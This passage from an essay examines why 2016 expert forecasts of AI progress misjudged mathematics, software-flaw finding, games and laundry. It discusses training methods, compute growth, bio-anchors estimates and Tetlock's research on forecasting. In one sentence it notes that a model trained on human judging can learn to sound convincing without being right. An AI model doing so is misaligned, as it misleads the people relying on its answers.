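Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects Moravec's paradox altogether. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he regards it as a statement about what AI researchers value more than a fact about AI. In his essay of the same name on AI as Normal Technology, he notes that the paradox would be convenient if it were true, because we could predict which abilities AI will gain next from how hard they are for people.

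His doubts seem justified. Striking pairs of examples are easy to find if you leave out everything that is easy for both people and computers, or hard for both. The paradox also can't be used to predict when AI will become able to do a task. Proving theorems was as hard for people in 1990 as in 2020, so nobody could have worked out from that difficulty that AI would start doing it in the 2020s.

### A method that few people expected

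In 2016 researchers usually trained a separate AI system for each task. The notes that accompanied the survey questions give examples of what was then new, including AlphaGo, networks that learned Atari games from the screen, and "Neural GPUs", which learned to add long numbers. The notes for the two mathematics questions mention no existing system.

The systems that later succeeded came from a different approach, which has three main steps.

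1. **Predicting text.** Developers train a large neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The collection includes textbooks, research papers and computer code. If the network gave the correct next piece a probability $p$, its penalty is $-\log p$, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. To predict the next line of a proof well, it helps to have learned some mathematics. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text itself contains the right answers.
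2. **Following instructions.** Developers then train the network on examples of requests and good replies, so that it tries to solve a problem instead of merely continuing the text.
3. **Practising on problems with checkable answers.** The model makes many attempts at each problem, and a program marks them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards.

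A simple version of the third step changes the network's internal numbers, $\theta$, in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $y_i$ is the model's $i$-th attempt. The reward $r_i$ is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it fails, and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The last part of the formula is the change to $\theta$ that would make attempt $y_i$ more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25.

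If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The first step therefore matters a great deal, because a network that began with random numbers would almost never produce a valid proof, so it would have no successes to learn from. A model that has read a lot of mathematics succeeds occasionally, and practice can build on those successes.

This method suits proofs and software flaws because a computer can check them cheaply and strictly. Lean can check a formal proof, and a test machine can confirm a crash or an attack. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof using Lean to check its proofs. Human judging is slow and expensive, and a model trained on it can learn to sound convincing without being right.

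Automatic checking also makes a finished model more useful. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In Sean Heelan's longer test on the kernel, 1 of 100 runs succeeded. If the true rate is 1%, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of finding such a flaw at least once. A model that is usually wrong can still find many flaws when a virtual machine can sort its correct output from the rest, as in OpenAI's search of October 2026.

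Robots benefit much less from this. If a robot needed a million one-minute attempts to learn to fold shirts, it would take almost two years without a break, and something would have to judge each result and crumple the shirt again. Robots can practise much faster in simulation, but simulated cloth doesn't behave quite like real cloth. There is also no substitute for the text used in the first step. The internet has many videos of people folding clothes, but they don't record how hard the fingers press.

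AI did worse at games than the respondents expected, which looks like a counterexample because games keep score automatically and can run faster than real time. But three of the five unfinished or doubtful game tasks (Go, the 20-minute Atari test and the unfamiliar game) limit practice, so AI can't make the huge number of attempts that the method needs. The other two, StarCraft and Angry Birds, have no such limit, but may have fallen short only because too little effort went into them.

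This explanation therefore fits the split between tasks better than the others, though a good fit is easy to find in hindsight. Companies also publish little about how they train their newest models, so it is uncertain how much each step contributed to the results of 2026.

The forecasts themselves provide some independent evidence. Between 2016 and 2022, as language models improved, the expected dates for the two mathematics tasks moved more than 20 years earlier, while those for most other tasks moved later. This fits with researchers having begun to see how AI could do mathematics, if that is what happened. Christian Szegedy, who was already working on machine learning for proofs, made the boldest forecast of 2019, although people are often optimistic about their own projects.

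An earlier forecast about jobs had failed in a similar way. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which occupations computers could take over. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, they assumed that programmers would have to plan explicitly for every contingency. Systems that learn from unlabelled data and generate text or images made that assumption obsolete.

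### Faster growth in computing and efficiency

Respondents to the 2016 survey knew that computing power mattered. AI Impacts told some of them that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and asked how much less progress AI would have made if the cost had fallen by a factor of only 5. The median answer was 50% less. The median was also 50% less for a decade with half as much progress in algorithms, and 30% less for one with half as much effort by researchers.

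But few people at the time used computing trends to predict dates. Muehlhauser gave such calculations very little weight, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the main obstacle. He also noted that estimates of how much computation the brain does differed by many orders of magnitude.

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to use these trends in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". She used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. She then estimated when developers could afford that much computation. Her central estimate for that date was in the 2050s.

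In a simple version of such a model, the *effective compute* available to developers grows each year by a factor $g$. This is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. If they need $R$ times as much as they have now, the wait in years is

$$t=\frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with later measurements. She was nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The measured figure was about 200%, roughly a tripling each year. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243.

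Computation grew by a measured factor of about 3.6 a year. Combined with Cotra's figure for algorithms, that means effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.7 a year, while the measured figure for algorithms raises the factor to 10.7. If developers needed a trillion times more effective compute than they had, they would reach it in about 18 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Cotra's own calculation was more complicated, but it was sensitive to growth in the same way. When John Crox put the measured figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

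Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 68% a year. She assumed slower growth because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test, but not for a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the simplest improvements.

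People disagree about whether this was Cotra's main mistake. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation such an AI needs, and that Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong. Astral Codex Ten had already argued, in effect, that the choice of anchor matters little, because keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Nobody can settle the question until such an AI exists.

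A reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that social pressure may have made a date in the 2050s feel reasonable, and that Cotra might have adjusted something else if the figure for algorithms had been higher. Scott Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose because she had only one usable study, but he could not rule the idea out. Similarly, Muehlhauser had noticed in 2015 that when he changed people's minds about one part of their reasoning, their overall date rarely moved.

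The extra computing power seems to have helped most where AI could learn from recorded data or practise against an automatic check. Faster growth alone can't explain the split between tasks, because cheaper computing and better algorithms also help robots and so should have brought every task forward. But the respondents of 2016 came fairly close on the total number of tasks AI would be able to do in ten years.

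### Would other experts have done better?

The people who answered the surveys knew machine learning, but most were not mathematicians or security specialists, and few had any training in forecasting. In other fields, expert knowledge has not reliably produced accurate forecasts. From 1984 to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the experts' forecasts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple formulas that extended existing trends.

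The experts Tetlock studied were also overconfident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. The AI researchers of 2016 did worse, since fewer than half of their most confident predictions have clearly come true.

Tetlock added that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. The 2016 forecasts fit this well, since respondents predicted short waits for Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry that proved too short, and long waits for mathematics that proved too long. But random dates would produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence that the respondents shared this tendency.

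Technology forecasts can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Verdolini, 2021) examined predictions of the 2019 cost of six energy technologies. Formulas based on past trends did better than experts, but every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. By contrast, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that only 4 of 40 breakthroughs predicted by *MIT Technology Review* had passed $10 billion in sales. The other 36 may still have worked, since sales are a harder test than feasibility.

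Nobody ran a comparable survey of mathematicians, so we can't tell whether they would have given earlier dates for theorems. They might have given later ones, because they know better how much a good paper requires. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh offers a small clue about robots. He asked specialists when machines would match humans in general, and the median answer was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 had said 2057. Roboticists might also have given later dates for laundry, but a difference of eight years is small compared with the disagreement within each group.

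A lack of forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain the errors either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a lower chance of Olympiad gold than the experts did. Training did improve accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later research programme. However, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the project's questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. The project therefore provides little evidence about how to forecast theorems 50 years away.

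### Bad luck, and how to correct a forecast

The respondents may also just have been unlucky, although the record seems at first to rule this out. AI could do, or probably could do, all 12 tasks involving images, sound, mathematics, code and science. The median chances that respondents gave those tasks multiply to about one in 2.4 million.

But these tasks are linked, as the two mathematics tasks are, because general learning methods, and often the same few models, made most of them feasible. It may be better to treat the outcomes as depending on a single uncertain event, the arrival of such methods within ten years. The respondents were reasonable but unlucky if they had privately given that event a 5% or 10% chance, and mistaken if they hadn't considered it. Nobody asked them, so we can't tell from the survey which was the case. Later forecasters also underestimated mathematics, which makes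 bad luck a less plausible explanation, but they were mostly surprised by the same development.

The new method and the faster growth in inputs are also hard to separate. Measures of algorithmic efficiency count better training methods as progress, and practising on millions of problems takes a lot of computing power. Both were probably necessary, and hasty guessing probably made the forecasting errors larger.

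These explanations imply different corrections to the forecasts. If growth in computing were the only cause, a forecaster should shorten every predicted wait. But halving all the waits predicted in 2016 would have put theorems at 25 years, which is still too long, and laundry at under three, which is even less accurate than the original forecast.

When forecasts are hasty guesses, the extreme ones should be moved towards the middle. The typical forecast across the 32 tasks was ten years. Moving each forecast halfway towards that figure would have changed the one for theorems from 50 years to 30, the Putnam from 35 to 22.5, laundry from 5.5 to about 8, and Angry Birds from 4 to 7. This adjustment would have improved all four forecasts without requiring any knowledge of AI.

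If the training method explains the split, forecasters should consider three conditions that help a machine learn a task: there are plenty of recorded examples, a computer can easily check the result, and the rules allow unlimited practice. Proving theorems and finding software flaws meet all three, while doing laundry meets only the last. These conditions could help forecasters predict the order in which machines will master tasks, but not the dates, and another new method could change the order again. For example, if simulated cloth became realistic enough for robots to practise on, learning to do laundry would become much more like learning to prove theorems in Lean.
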